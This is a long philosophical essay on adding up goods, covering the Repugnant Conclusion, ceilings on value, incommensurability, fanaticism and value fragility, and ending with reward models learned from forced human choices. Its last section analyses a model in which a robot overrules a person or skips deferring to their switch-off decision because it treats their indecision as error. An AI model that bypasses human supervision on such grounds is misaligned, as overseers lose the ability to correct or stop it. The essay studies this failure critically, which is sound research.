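If a utility function adds weighted goods together without limit, enough small goods outweigh a great one, whichever weight a person commits to. Many people find this hard to accept. At a weight of 0.5, for example, eleven units of music with no friendship beat the evening with the friend. Similarly, if a great good counts for 1,000 and a small one for 0.01, then 100,001 small goods outweigh the great one. If each small good counted for a thousand times less, it would take about a thousand times as many.

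Philosophers call a scale Archimedean if enough of a smaller good can always outweigh a greater one. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz point out in *Value Superiority* (2015) that such a scale seems to fit how people usually think about adding goods. For example, someone who prefers a week in Stockholm to a week in Copenhagen would probably choose Copenhagen if that trip were long enough.

### Drab lives, an oyster and dust specks

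The best-known objection is the philosopher Derek Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion. It states that for any population of at least ten billion people, all with a very high quality of life, some much larger population would be better, other things being equal, even though its members' lives are barely worth living. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* (2006) quotes his original wording. If an excellent life counts for 100 and a drab one for 0.1, just over ten trillion drab lives outweigh ten billion excellent ones. Parfit imagined that the only good things in the drab lives might be potatoes and muzak, the bland music played in lifts.

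Arrhenius and Andersson (2022), in *The Repugnant Conclusion*, stress that this problem arises not only for utilitarians but for any moral theory on which welfare matters at least when everything else is equal.

Roger Crisp's 1997 example has the same form within one life. A soul waiting to be born can have the life of the composer Joseph Haydn, who will write great music, enjoy success and die at 77. Or it can have the life of an oyster, which can last as long as the soul likes but contains only mild pleasure, like that of floating very drunk in a warm bath. If each hour of mild pleasure adds the same value, the oyster's life is better once it is long enough. Parfit similarly compared the Century of Ecstasy, a hundred years of extremely high quality, with the Drab Eternity, an endless life of muzak and potatoes. He thought that every day of the Drab Eternity would have some value, but that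 the century would still be the better life.

In T. M. Scanlon's 1998 example, a man called Jones is in the transmitter room of a television station when equipment falls on his arm and starts giving him very painful shocks. To free him now, the station would have to interrupt a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. His injury won't get worse if he waits an hour for the match to end, but the pain will continue. Scanlon thought the station should free him at once, however many people are watching.

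In 2007 Yudkowsky compared fifty years of torture for one person with a barely noticeable speck of dust in the eye for each of an enormous number of people. The number is a tower of exponents, 3 to the power of 3 to the power of 3 and so on, with more than seven trillion 3s. Unlike Scanlon, he accepts the result of adding up the harms and thinks the torture is the lesser evil.

These cases don't all test the same thing. In the transmitter room, Jones suffers so that others can be entertained, and someone could object that this is unfair even if they thought the viewers' enjoyment adds up without limit. Nobody is treated unfairly when the soul in Crisp's example chooses the oyster's life, so that example is the closest to a person weighing their own friendship against their own music.

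### A ceiling on small goods

A utility function does not have to be additive. Suppose that *n* small goods are together worth 10(1 − e^(−*n*/1000)), where e is about 2.718. The first small good still adds almost exactly 0.01. A thousand of them are worth 6.3 and five thousand are worth 9.93, but no number of them is worth 10. A great good worth 1,000 therefore outweighs any number of small ones, although 694 small ones are enough to outweigh a middling good worth 5.

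This function is also compatible with Harsanyi's theorem, as long as the curve belongs to a single shard's own score.

The total stays below the ceiling because each further good adds less than the one before. After five thousand small goods, the next one adds about 0.00007, roughly 1/150 of what the first one added. This is plausible for someone who has already heard five thousand songs, but much less plausible when each good goes to a different person, since the five-thousandth viewer may enjoy the match as much as the first. The value of doing someone a small favour would also depend on how many strangers had already received it.

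A hedonist, who thinks pleasure is the only good, has to decide what the ceiling applies to. If it applies to the amount of pleasure, then however long the oyster lives, it never has as much pleasure as Haydn, and the hedonist can still say that more pleasure is always better. If it applies to how much pleasure improves a life, the oyster eventually has more pleasure than Haydn, but the extra pleasure hardly improves its life. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz point out that the hedonist must then give up the claim that more pleasure is always better.

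### From a great good to a small one by small steps

Spectrum arguments are a problem for the ceiling. Parfit's version, the Continuum Argument, starts with a large group of people who all have excellent lives. A much larger group with very slightly worse lives seems better, because the extra lives seem to make up for the tiny loss in quality. A third group, even larger and with slightly worse lives than the second, seems better still. After enough steps, the lives are barely worth living. If "better than" is transitive, the last group is better than the first, which is the Repugnant Conclusion. A similar series could lead from Haydn's life to the oyster's.

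Anyone who uses the function with a ceiling has to reject one of these steps. To see which one, let *n* hours of quality *q* be worth 1000*q*(1 − e^(−*n*/1000)). For hours of quality 0.01, this is the same formula as before, and one hour of quality 1,000 is worth just under 1,000. Now let each step lower the quality by a tenth and add just enough hours to raise the total slightly. After 65 steps, the quality is about 1.06, and some 2,900 hours are worth a little more than the original hour. After the next step, the quality is about 0.955, and no number of hours is worth more than 955. The person must therefore prefer 2,900 hours of one quality to a trillion hours of a quality only a tenth lower.

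A different curve would move the break to another step but would not remove it. Hájek and Rabinowicz (2021), in *Degrees of commensurability and the repugnant conclusion*, show that every complete and transitive ranking has such a break if it puts the last group below the first. Suppose that we make each group large enough to be at least as good as the one before, whenever any size would be enough:

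1. If every group were at least as good as the one before it, the last would be at least as good as the first, by transitivity. So some group is not at least as good as the one before.
2. Because the ranking is complete, that group must be worse than the one before.
3. We would have made the group larger if that had helped. So any group with the same quality of life, whatever its size, is worse than the one before.

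Larry Temkin responds by giving up transitivity, so that each group can be better than the one before even though the last is worse than the first. A utility function rules this out, because its values would have to rise at every step and end lower than they began. Nebel (2018), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Transitivity of Better Than*, also argues that giving up transitivity leads to absurdity. He uses spectrum arguments built from combinations of good and bad experiences to show that opponents of transitivity would have to call something good worse than something that isn't good.

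Budolfson and Spears (2022) write in *Does the Repugnant Conclusion Have Important Implications for Axiology* that formal arguments have proven that anyone who avoids the Repugnant Conclusion must reject at least one premise. The remaining responses differ in which premise they reject and what they replace it with.

### Superior goods

One response is to accept the break and hold that great goods belong to a higher class than small ones. W. D. Ross thought in 1930 that no amount of pleasure equals any amount of virtue. John Stuart Mill had earlier said that one pleasure is superior in quality to another if people who know both would not give it up for any quantity of the other.

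Arrhenius and Rabinowicz call one good strongly superior to another if any amount of it is better than any amount of the other, and weakly superior if some large enough amount of it is better than any amount of the other. These correspond to Griffin's trumping and discontinuity. Parfit's claim about the Century of Ecstasy needs only weak superiority, because a century of ecstasy can outrank any amount of muzak and potatoes even if five minutes of ecstasy do not.

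Arrhenius and Rabinowicz prove that if one good is superior to another in either sense, and a long series of slight worsenings leads from the first to the second, then somewhere in the series one good is weakly superior to another that is only marginally worse. They think this result could either count against superiority altogether or show that superiority is a less radical difference in value than it sounds.

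The formula for hours supports the milder reading. If hours cannot be divided, one hour of quality 1,000 is strongly superior to hours of quality 0.01, because no number of those is worth 10. But no level is strongly superior to the next one down, because two hours at the lower level always beat one hour at the higher level. At the first step, two lower-quality hours are worth 1,798, while one higher-quality hour is worth just under 1,000. Each level is only weakly superior to the next, because its ceiling is slightly higher. *Millian Superiorities* makes the general point that a series of slight worsenings can lead to a strongly inferior good without strong superiority between any two neighbours, whereas weak superiority between the ends requires weak superiority between some neighbours.

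Even so, it is hard to believe that a trillion hours could not make up for a loss of quality that a person might barely notice. Strong superiority can be even harder to accept. On Ross's view, for example, the slightest virtue is better than any amount of pleasure.

### Gaps along the chain

Parfit hoped to avoid saying that a much larger group with slightly worse lives is worse. He suggested that at some steps towards the Repugnant Conclusion, the larger group is neither better nor worse than the smaller one, only "imprecisely equal" to it. Those steps are then not improvements, so transitivity no longer leads to the conclusion. Treating the two groups as incomparable, or as on a par in Chang's sense, would have the same effect.

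With only one gap, we can deny that the last group is better than the first, but we can't say, as Parfit did, that it is worse. Suppose the only gap is between the tenth and eleventh groups. Then the tenth is better than the first, and the last is better than the eleventh. If the last were worse than the first, the eleventh would be worse than the tenth, and there would be no gap between them. Toby Handfield showed in 2014 that two gaps are enough to avoid this contradiction.

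A gap must also persist however large the larger group becomes, because the spectrum argument lets each group be as large as we like. In the earlier example of friendship and music, adding enough music closes the gaps. If every weight on friendship from 0.4 to 0.6 is admissible, the evening with the friend, A = (8, 2), is unranked against (0, 10), but (0, 15) beats A at every admissible weight. A person with partly incommensurable values of this kind must still agree that enough music outweighs the evening with the friend.

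For the gap to last, the admissible weights on music would have to include values arbitrarily close to zero, but then no amount of music could make up for even the slightest loss of friendship. Parfit seems to accept a similar result for populations, since he suggests that no gain in numbers ever outweighs a slight loss in quality. Hájek and Rabinowicz consider this needlessly radical. It would mean that adding millions of people could not make a world better if everyone's excellent life lost one second of pleasure.

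They propose gaps at only some steps, and explain why people overlook them. In their model, one thing is better than another if every permissible ranking puts it higher, and "almost better" if nearly all of them do. Imagine four groups of people, each much larger than the last, who spend their lives listening to Bach, Strauss, the saxophonist Kenny G and a local army band. Everyone agrees that a drop from music to muzak is too great for numbers to make up for, but three permissible rankings place the drop at different points:

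| | Muzak starts with the band | Muzak starts with Kenny G | Muzak starts with Strauss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | Kenny G | Strauss | Bach |
| Second | Strauss | Bach | Army band |
| Third | Bach | Army band | Kenny G |
| Worst | Army band | Kenny G | Strauss |

Two of the three rankings favour each step down from Bach to the army band, but all three put Bach above the band. With 101 groups and 100 rankings built in the same way, 99 rankings can favour each step, a different 99 each time, while all 100 put the first group above the last. People who consider one step at a time easily mistake a change that almost all the rankings favour for one that is simply better.

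This model explains the argument's appeal better than Parfit does, but each ranking still contains a sharp drop. Hájek and Rabinowicz acknowledge that their model needs one as long as the permissible rankings are complete, although they don't have to say where it is.

Chang thinks Parfit's solution still requires too much. Her example in *Parity, Imprecise Comparability, and the Repugnant Conclusion* is a range of upper-middle-class lives. On Parfit's view, no group of people just below that range, even an infinite one, could be better than any group within it. She finds this dubious and proposes that the groups in the range are on a par with one another, which allows some group further down to be better than some of them.

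But parity also has to hold as the numbers increase. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Chang conceded in 2022 that it usually doesn't, since a large enough rise in salary can settle a choice between two careers. She thinks it might hold in a spectrum of this kind, however. If it does, no number of lives at the next level is better than the previous group, which is close to the claim she found dubious.

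"Better" may also be vague, so that no fact determines where the break is. Thomas (2021), in *Are Spectrum Arguments Defused by Vagueness?*, argues that vagueness may often be the most natural diagnosis. Handfield and Rabinowicz (2018), in *Incommensurability and vagueness in spectrum arguments*, agree that incommensurability and vagueness can each block the argument formally. But they argue that when one end of the series is radically better than the other, the incommensurability or vagueness must also be radical, which makes both solutions harder to accept than their supporters had noticed.

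### Several values at once

The drab population has a far lower average quality of life than the excellent one, and the oyster has no friends and achieves nothing. Counting average quality of life, friendship and achievement as separate values does not stop small pleasures from outweighing them if the value of those pleasures can still grow without limit.

Suppose a population's score is its total welfare plus a million times its average. Moving from lives at 100 to lives at 0.1 then lowers the average's contribution by 99.9 million points, which about a billion more lives at 0.1 would offset. Giving weight to equality doesn't help either, because everyone within each population is equally well off.

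Having several values makes it easier to rank Haydn's life above the oyster's, however long the oyster lives, if each value has a ceiling. Suppose that friendship, achievement, music, understanding and pleasure each score at most 10. If Haydn scores 8 on each, his life scores 40, while the oyster's can never score more than 10 because it contains only pleasure. This is more satisfying than a ceiling on pleasure alone because it identifies what the oyster lacks. But a series of small steps can still remove Haydn's other goods while lengthening his life, so someone who ranks lives this way must deny that every step is an improvement.

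The break may be less arbitrary in such a case. Hájek and Rabinowicz suggest that if a person's connections with other people gradually weaken, the person may at some point become unable to flourish. A small loss of connection at that point would also bring a large loss, the end of the person's flourishing. This explanation works only if flourishing stops abruptly. If it fades as gradually as the connections do, the spectrum argument applies to flourishing as well.

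### Accepting the conclusion

Yudkowsky accepts that enough specks outweigh the torture, and the philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö accepts the Repugnant Conclusion. People who take this view often say that our intuitions are unreliable because nobody can grasp such large numbers. *Foundations for Non-Aggregative Ethics* illustrates the point with a stagehand who collapses just before an opera begins. It seems obvious that someone should help at once, even if the delay affects a googol people (1 followed by a hundred zeros). But people picture much the same thing whether they imagine a trillion grains of sand or a googol. If they could picture a googol people waiting, they might think the delay a disaster.

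The paper defends the opposite view, that what happens to different people can never be added together. Suppose one person's best time over a hundred metres is twenty seconds, another's is nineteen and Usain Bolt's is about nine and a half. Bolt is a much better sprinter than either, but it makes no sense to ask how many ordinary runners together have more sprinting ability than he does. It might likewise make no sense to add up the moral importance of what happens to each person.

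This comparison is suggestive but not conclusive, because other properties, such as weight, do add up across people. It also gives no reason to doubt that goods add up within one life. Haydn and the oyster each have only one life, and the person choosing between the friend and the concert is also comparing goods within one life.

*Foundations for Non-Aggregative Ethics* also criticises a popular compromise, on which small claims add up except when someone has a much stronger competing claim. This would explain why the number of children matters when we choose between two sites for a playground, while the number of operagoers doesn't matter when the stagehand needs help. Suppose that a googol people wait a few minutes only because the stage manager was chatting. No stronger claim competes with theirs, so the compromise implies that the delays add up to a catastrophe, yet they still seem unimportant.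 Either this intuition is wrong, which makes the intuition about the stagehand suspect too, or the delays never add up. A ceiling on the total badness of small harms would avoid this dilemma, because the delays could add up without ever amounting to much.

One argument that enough small goods can outweigh a great one relies on everyday risks rather than imagined crowds. On a podcast, Aaron Bergman defended the view that no amount of happiness could justify creating some amounts of suffering. Daniel Filan replied that people risk terrible things for small pleasures all the time, for example by going to a beach where there might be a shark. He asked about a gamble with a tiny chance of extreme suffering and otherwise great pleasure, which he considered similar to a choice in which one person suffers and many others benefit. Bergman firmly rejected the gamble when the chance of suffering was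 1%, was undecided at one in a million, and no longer objected when the chance was small enough. But he trusted his judgement about crowds more, because people are tempted to treat tiny chances as zero.

The ceiling also weakens Filan's argument. Suppose a great good is worth 1,000 and a small one 0.01. Under an additive function, risking the great good for a small one is worthwhile whenever the chance of losing the great good is below about one in 100,000. Under the function with a ceiling, nearly the same risk is worthwhile for the first small good, but once the person has five thousand of them, the chance must be below about one in 15 million. A person can therefore go to the beach now and then without agreeing that enough trips would be worth a life.

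### What shards can explain

Shard theory explains scope insensitivity, the tendency to offer hardly more to save many lives than to save a few, and the same explanation applies to large numbers of small goods. If concern for others grew out of helping one person or a few, the shard's bid levels off as the numbers grow, much like the function with a ceiling. In the transmitter room, Jones's pain closely resembles the situations that formed the shard, while the viewers are presented only as a number. The same account would explain why an endless supply of the oyster's pleasure has little appeal, since a person has never been rewarded for adding another thousand years to a life.

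Someone who accepts the Repugnant Conclusion can use this explanation to dismiss the intuition against it as a side effect of learning from small groups. Someone who rejects it can reply that a person's values consist of shards, so a bid that levels off shows that the person cares less about each further good. Bergman and Filan disagreed in a similar way about the wish to stay alive. Bergman thought that if evolution gave people a strong wish to live, the wish is more plausibly irrational. Filan thought that evolution had probably worked by making people truly want to live, so the explanation supports the wish.

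The explanation alone settles neither dispute, because correct intuitions have causes too. It also applies equally to great and small goods. If the levelling off of people's responses to a good proved that its value had a ceiling, the value of saving lives would have a ceiling too, which few people would accept once they noticed it.

A more informative test is whether a person still endorses the response after learning where it came from. Someone might say that the millionth viewer's enjoyment matters as much as the first's, even though they cannot feel the difference. In that case, a function that levels off describes the limits of their imagination and misrepresents their values. But the same person might think that after a million hours in a warm bath, another hour would add almost nothing to their life. The levelling off would then be part of what they value, and they would have a reason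 to choose Haydn's life that does not depend on failing to grasp a large number.

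## Can a great good justify giving up all the small ones?

The opposite worry is that people would give up all the small goods for one great one. Someone might work out that an hour with friends adds slightly more to their total than an hour of anything else, and conclude that they should give up music, cooking and walks.

### Dividing a budget

Suppose a person has 100 units of time to divide between one large value and ten small ones. Each unit adds 1.1 to the total if it goes to the large value and 1.0 if it goes to a small one. The best plan gives all 100 units to the large value, for a total of 110, because moving any unit to a small value loses 0.1. Even at a rate of 1.001 the large value would get all the time, but at 0.999 it would get none.

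Now suppose the small values have diminishing returns, so that *x* units of time on one are worth 5 ln(1 + *x*), while the large value stays at 1.1 per unit. Extra time on a small value then adds 5/(1 + *x*) per unit, a rate that starts at 5 and falls to 1.1 when *x* is about 3.5. The best plan therefore gives each small value about 3.5 units, or 35 in total, and the rest to the large value. This plan is worth about 147, compared with 110 if the large value gets everything.

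With 10,000 units, the small values still get 35 in total. Their share falls from 35% to 0.35%, but the person doesn't abandon them. If the large value also has diminishing returns, say 10 ln(1 + *x*), every value keeps a roughly steady share:

| | Large value, of 100 | Each small value, of 100 | Large value, of 10,000 | Each small value, of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All linear | 100 | 0 | 10,000 | 0 |
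| Only the small values logarithmic | 64.5 | 3.5 | 9,964.5 | 3.5 |
| All logarithmic | 17.5 | 8.25 | 1,667.5 | 833.25 |

The person maximises a single utility function in every row, so whether the small values are left with nothing depends on the function's shape, not on there being only one function.

But diminishing returns don't always protect the small values. The first unit of a small value adds at most 5, so if the large value were worth more than 5 per unit, the small ones would again get nothing. Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in *No Easy Eutopia*, think the best uses of resources may be far better than almost all others. They quote Bertrand Russell, who wrote that he would often have sacrificed the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love. They suspect he was exaggerating, but in a survey they cite, more than half of the respondents rated their most intense experience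 at least twice as intense as their second most intense.

Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that if value is also linear in resources, the best future contains as many copies as possible of the single most efficient arrangement, much like the universe tiled with minimal dogs and diamonds.

Maximising a linear utility function can still preserve small values, depending on the available options. Turner's agent maximised a weighted sum of dogs and diamonds and got 6 of one and 8 of the other, because each extra dog meant giving up more diamonds than the last.

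Diminishing returns also matter less when the amount to be divided is small compared with what each option already has. A gift of 100 dollars hardly changes what a charity with a budget of millions can do with its next dollar, so a donor who cares only about results has reason to give it all to the best charity. But someone who has spent a hundred evenings in a row with friends will probably get much less out of the next one. This may be why concentrating everything on one good seems more sensible in charity than in a person's own life.

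Linear values cause a further problem when they are partly incommensurable. Suppose a person has ten free hours, each worth one point of friendship or one of music, and every weight on friendship from 0.4 to 0.6 is admissible. At a weight of 0.51, all ten hours go to friendship, and at 0.49 they all go to music. The person's values favour neither weight, yet the choice between them determines whether the person has any time for music. If each score were instead the logarithm of the hours spent, the person would spend 5.1 hours on friendship at a weight of 0.51 and 4.9 hours at 0.49. Across the whole admissible range, friendship would get between four and six hours.

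### Trumping makes the neglect worse

Ranking the values instead of adding them together would not make the small ones safer. If friendship always comes before music, music can affect a choice only when two options are equally good for friendship, and real options almost never tie exactly.

Even when two evenings seem equally good for friendship, one will usually offer a slightly better chance of, say, the friend dropping by. Any such difference settles the choice, so music never affects it, and the person behaves like someone who doesn't care about music. In the budget example, a value that trumps the others gets all 10,000 units, even if the last unit adds almost nothing.

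Rounding friendship scores to whole numbers would create more ties, so music could be used to choose between options scoring 7.99 and 8. But 7.49 and 7.51 would round to 7 and 8, so a trivial gain in friendship would outrank any amount of music. Under uncertainty, music would again rarely matter, because two options will rarely have exactly the same chance of crossing a rounding boundary.

Griffin's weaker condition, discontinuity, leaves more room for small values if it means that the person turns to music once they have enough friendship. This works well if they can be sure of having enough. Otherwise they may keep devoting resources to making friendship more secure, much as Ruthenis's agent might keep guarding its 1,000 ice creams.

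Trumping saves effort, since someone deciding how to rescue Jones from the transmitter room doesn't need to estimate how much each viewer is enjoying the match. But an ordinary utility function that gives his pain enough weight leads to the same decision with little calculation, and small goods can still determine the choice between two equally quick ways of freeing him.

### Losing one value entirely

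Yudkowsky argued in *Value is Fragile* (2009) that leaving out a single value can ruin everything. He imagined a mind with almost all human values except boredom, the desire not to keep doing the same thing. It might find one excellent experience and replay it forever. Another mind might want to feel that it had made a discovery or helped a friend, without caring whether it really had. A third might make real discoveries but have no conscious experience, so that nobody enjoyed them, although Yudkowsky wasn't sure that such a mind is possible. He thought that more than one value is this critical, but not that all of them are.

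A maximiser would spend nothing on a value missing from its function, but if the total is the sum of the separate values, losing one leaves the worth of the others unchanged. Suppose the person in the budget example forgets one of the ten small values and spends the 3.5 units meant for it on the large one. If the small values have diminishing returns and the large one is linear, the total falls from 146.7 to 143.0, a loss of 2.5%.

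The loss is much worse if values multiply. In a simple model, Moorhouse and MacAskill treat the value of the future as the product of several independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. With five factors, the average factor is 0.5 but the average product is only about 0.03, and about three quarters of futures score below 0.034. They suggest that a person's wellbeing may work similarly. Someone with good friends, enough money and satisfying work but severe chronic pain may have a life closer to average than to excellent.

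*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* objects that this model leaves out futures of negative value. Allowing negative factors would not fix this, because two negative factors multiply to a positive value. A product is therefore at best a model of how good things depend on one another.

Still, a person who maximised a product would look after every value, because leaving any at zero would make the product zero. With 100 units to divide among eleven equally productive values, they would give each about nine. Multiplying the values makes it ruinous to omit one from the function, but it also gives someone with the right function the strongest reason to neglect none of them. Yudkowsky's argument therefore counts against using a function that omits something important, but gives no reason to think a complete one would abandon the small values.

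*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) warns that strong pressure to maximise one value encourages a system to exploit shortcuts that raise whatever it measures. The same distinction applies here, because a function that includes many values need not put all the pressure on one of them.

Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) show in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* that including every value is not enough if the exchange rates between them are wrong. In their example, an artificial agent runs a restaurant and cares about both the number of meals it serves and how satisfied its customers are. Better ingredients please customers but leave money for fewer meals. The researchers prove that for any outcome where the agent can't increase meals or satisfaction without reducing the other, some function that always increases with both ranks that outcome highest. These outcomes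 include one with the most meals and no satisfaction.

They stress that the proof shows only that such functions exist, not how likely an agent is to have one. Requiring value to increase with both meals and satisfaction is also a weak condition, because it allows exchange rates that no restaurant owner would accept. A person who considers only weights from 0.4 to 0.6 has already ruled out the most extreme rates.

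The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines the general claim about fragility in *An Even Deeper Atheism*. He agrees with Katja Grace that Yudkowsky's examples involve rather specific differences in values, so they don't show that every small difference is ruinous. The closest thing to a formal argument he has seen is that two slightly different functions may rank familiar options similarly but diverge over a vastly larger range. An agent that searches that larger range for the highest score on one function may then choose an option that scores no better on the other than one picked at random.

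Carlsmith does not consider this argument airtight, because it still needs an account of when and why the agreement breaks down. The example of the ten free hours gives part of that account, since weights of 0.49 and 0.51 lead to opposite lives when the scores are linear but to nearly the same life when they are logarithmic.

Carlsmith also points out that the argument would apply to differences between people. Some of his friends would be happy with a future of endlessly repeated bliss, or of pleasant experiences unconnected with reality. If Yudkowsky is right, these friends' ideal futures are worthless. A person's values might also change slightly by next year, and so lead to a future that is worthless by their current standards. Carlsmith doesn't accept this extreme conclusion. He thinks much of the danger comes from imagining one agent with complete control that optimises as hard as it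 can, whereas people with different values live together partly because nobody has such control.

Something similar may be true within a person. If several shards influence each week's plans, a small error in the strength of one is unlikely to determine the person's whole life. A fixed utility function that the person applies to every decision removes this protection.

### Tiny chances of enormous goods

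Even a very unlikely great good can displace small ones. *In Defense of Moderation* (Barrett, 2024) calls a decision theory fanatical if, for any sure good and any chance above zero, however tiny, it prefers that chance of some large enough finite value to the sure good. Maximising expected value is fanatical if value has no upper limit. For example, if a sure evening is worth 10, a one-in-a-billion chance of anything worth more than 10 billion has a higher expected value.

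Moorhouse and MacAskill compare a guaranteed future in which a hundred billion people live free and wonderfully happy lives with a gamble that has a 0.001% chance of producing a near-best future and otherwise ends in human extinction. On a linear view, the gamble is vastly better, because the guaranteed future uses only the resources of one solar system.

Partial incommensurability does not prevent fanaticism. Suppose the person can have either the concert, B = (3, 7), for certain, or a one-in-a-million chance of a huge amount of friendship and otherwise nothing. If every weight on friendship from 0.4 to 0.6 is admissible, the gamble is worse when the prize is below about 7.7 million points, better when it is above 13.5 million, and unranked against the concert in between. Trumping is even more fanatical, because the prize need not be large.

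A ceiling on value prevents fanaticism, the preference for a tiny chance of a vast good over a sure smaller one. If nothing can be worth more than 1,000, a one-in-a-billion chance of anything is worth at most a millionth. But *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2020) argues that avoiding fanaticism has severe drawbacks, including having to refuse trades that seem attractive. Suppose someone starts with a sure good and repeatedly accepts a chance 1% smaller than the last in return for a vastly greater prize. After about 2,060 trades, the chance of getting anything is about one in a billion. Anyone who prefers the original sure good must think that at least one of the trades was not worth making, however much it increased the prize.

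Rejecting fanaticism creates another problem for anyone who accepts scale independence, the principle that multiplying all the values in two gambles by the same number should not change which is better. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of Wilkinson's paper, such a person must sometimes prefer a chance of gaining 0.0000001 to an almost equal chance of gaining something astronomically large. A function with a ceiling avoids this because it violates scale independence.

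Wilkinson adds that rankings may depend on remote events that the choice can't affect, such as what happened in ancient Egypt. If the value of the whole world has a ceiling, for example, how much a new good adds depends on how much good there has already been. This objection is less troubling for a ceiling on what music can add to one person's life.

Tarsney (2023) argues in *Against Anti-Fanaticism* that even opponents of fanaticism who accept these costs cannot satisfy the intuitions against it in full generality, and that trying to do so almost inevitably leads to circular preferences. Barrett nevertheless defends a moderate view. A person planning an ordinary evening doesn't need to resolve this dispute. If no evening can score more than 10 for friendship or for music, a one-in-a-million chance of a perfect evening is worth less than a good concert.

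### Does the great good make up for the loss?

A person is plainly right to leave a concert to save a drowning child, even if the musicians will never play together again. Giving up a small good for a great one is therefore not repugnant in itself.

The sacrifice is harder to accept when a person loses all of a value rather than one instance of it. Never hearing music again is a much greater loss than missing one concert. Diminishing returns explain why, since the only concert in a year adds more than the fiftieth. The gain may also be too small or too unlikely to justify the sacrifice, as when the large value yields 1.1 per unit and the others yield 1.0.

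Sometimes the sacrifice seems wrong because nobody considered the other goods. *Value is Complex and Fragile* retells a story about a machine that produces any outcome its owner specifies. The owner asks it to get their mother out of a burning building unharmed. Thirteen firemen rush in and one carries her out, but the rest die or suffer crippling injuries. Saving one life this way was a mistake by the owner's own standards, and a utility function that counted the firemen would have ranked the outcome much lower.

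The hardest cases involve many rescues in a row. Suppose each time the person could buy a concert ticket, the same money would help save a life. Each sacrifice looks right, but together they leave the person without any music. If a life matters more than even the last concert, diminishing returns won't prevent this, and a correct function will rank the life without music higher. Someone who finds this too demanding can still accept the ranking. As Moorhouse and MacAskill note, a moral view can assign a value to every outcome without always requiring people to bring about the best one.

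Maximisers have a strong reply to the complaint that the small values get nothing. If the weights are correct, the total already includes everything the small values would have added, and the great good is still worth more. Subtracting their loss again would count it twice. If someone agrees that the rates are 1.1 and 1.0 and that returns never diminish, but still thinks a varied life would be better, they must value variety itself, which the function has left out.

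A utility function can easily include a bonus for preserving each small value. If each small value earns one extra point when it gets at least one unit, the best plan gives one unit to each and 90 to the large value, for a total of 119, compared with 110 for giving everything to the large value. On this view, finding a sacrifice repugnant is evidence that the function is wrong, but not a reason to do without one.

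People who think values are incommensurable can answer that a higher total doesn't replace what was lost. Someone who loses a ten-dollar note and finds a twenty has nothing to miss, but someone who gives up the piano to spend more time with friends may have a better life overall that is still without music. A single number doesn't show this difference. If an hour of each has a weight of 0.5, ten hours of friendship and ten hours of music both score 5.

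This is a good reason to feel regret and to keep a record of the separate scores, but it doesn't show that the trade was wrong. The concert the rescuer misses is irreplaceable too, so if losing something irreplaceable always ruled out a trade, the rescuer would have to stay at the concert.

The answer is stronger when values are partly incommensurable, because the maximisers' reply assumes that some weights are correct, and such values have no single correct weight. If the person with ten free hours moves from an even split between friendship and music to spending them all on friendship, the total rises from 5 to 6 if friendship's weight is 0.6 but falls to 4 if it is 0.4. A function that gives friendship a weight of 0.51 recommends giving up music entirely, even though the person's values don't settle whether the extra friendship makes up for the lost music.

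## What happens when an AI system learns one utility function from values like these?

Someone who gives friendship a weight of 0.51 can remember choosing the number and change it later, but an AI system trained on people's choices may end up with such a weight although nobody chose it. Developers often have a language model write two answers to the same question and ask a person which they prefer. They use many such choices to train a reward model, which scores each answer and predicts that people will prefer the one with the higher score. They then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. Because the reward model gives every answer a single number, it is a utility function, and it ranks answers that the people who supplied the data may have been unable to rank.

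Benavoli and colleagues point out that these people usually have to pick one of the two answers and cannot reply that the answers are incomparable.

### What a forced choice records

Suppose a person chooses between the evening with the friend, A = (8, 2), and the concert, B = (3, 7). If they choose once, the data will show a preference for one, even if the person has none. If they choose many times and pick A half the time, they may be indifferent and choosing at random. They may be torn, because every weight on friendship from 0.4 to 0.6 is admissible and they use a different one each time. Or they may be inconsistent, with a settled weight of 0.5 that they apply with random errors.

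The improved evening, A+ = (8.5, 2), could help tell a torn person from an inconsistent one. Benavoli and colleagues derive an approximate formula for the choices of a torn person whose weight varies at random. If the weight averages 0.5 and falls between 0.4 and 0.6 about 95% of the time, the person picks A+ over B in 68% of choices. An inconsistent person whose errors are equally large in every comparison can match that figure, but will then also pick A+ over A only 68% of the time. The torn person never picks A over A+, because A+ is better at every weight.

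| | Picks A over B | Picks A+ over B | Picks A+ over A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Torn | 50% | 68% | 100% |
| Inconsistent | 50% | 68% | 68% |

Developers would see these percentages only if the same person answered each question many times. Even then, the torn person's answers would also fit someone who has a settled weight of 0.5 but makes larger errors when the two evenings are less alike.

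*AI Agents and Hard Choices* describes a further ambiguity in recorded choices. Someone who chooses a holiday in Lisbon over one in Barcelona may have preferred Lisbon all along, picked it arbitrarily, or been torn at first and come to prefer it by thinking it over, and the record is the same in each case. The paper also gives a reason to doubt that a button marked "incommensurable" would help, which is that people would have to distinguish incommensurability from uncertainty and indifference, and this takes careful conceptual work.

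This seems too pessimistic about indifference, since Nielsen and Rigotti's participants rarely seem to have confused "don't know" with "the same". A "don't know" button could therefore distinguish many gaps in people's preferences from ties, but not from uncertainty.

### When indecision looks like error

If a machine mistakes a person who is torn between values for one who makes errors, it may have a reason to avoid that person's supervision. Benavoli and colleagues show this in a model where a robot tries to satisfy a person's preferences, which it learns from the person's choices. The robot has a plan that might improve on what the person is doing now. It can carry out the plan, drop it, or defer to the person, who then either lets the robot go ahead or switches it off.

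If the person never makes errors, the robot loses nothing by deferring, and deferring is its best option when it is unsure what the person wants. But if the person makes errors and the robot knows their utility function exactly, deferring is never best. Suppose the robot plans to replace B with A+, and knows that B is worth 5 and A+ is worth 5.25. If the person approves the plan only 68% of the time, deferring gives them about 5.17 on average, while going ahead without asking gives them 5.25.

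Benavoli and colleagues then prove that a fully rational person with two utility functions looks error-prone if they must choose between options they cannot compare. The robot would therefore overrule the torn person too. But the torn person is not making an error when they pick B over A+, because some admissible weights favour B. The values of 5 and 5.25 depend on a weight of 0.5, which nothing in the person's values singles out.

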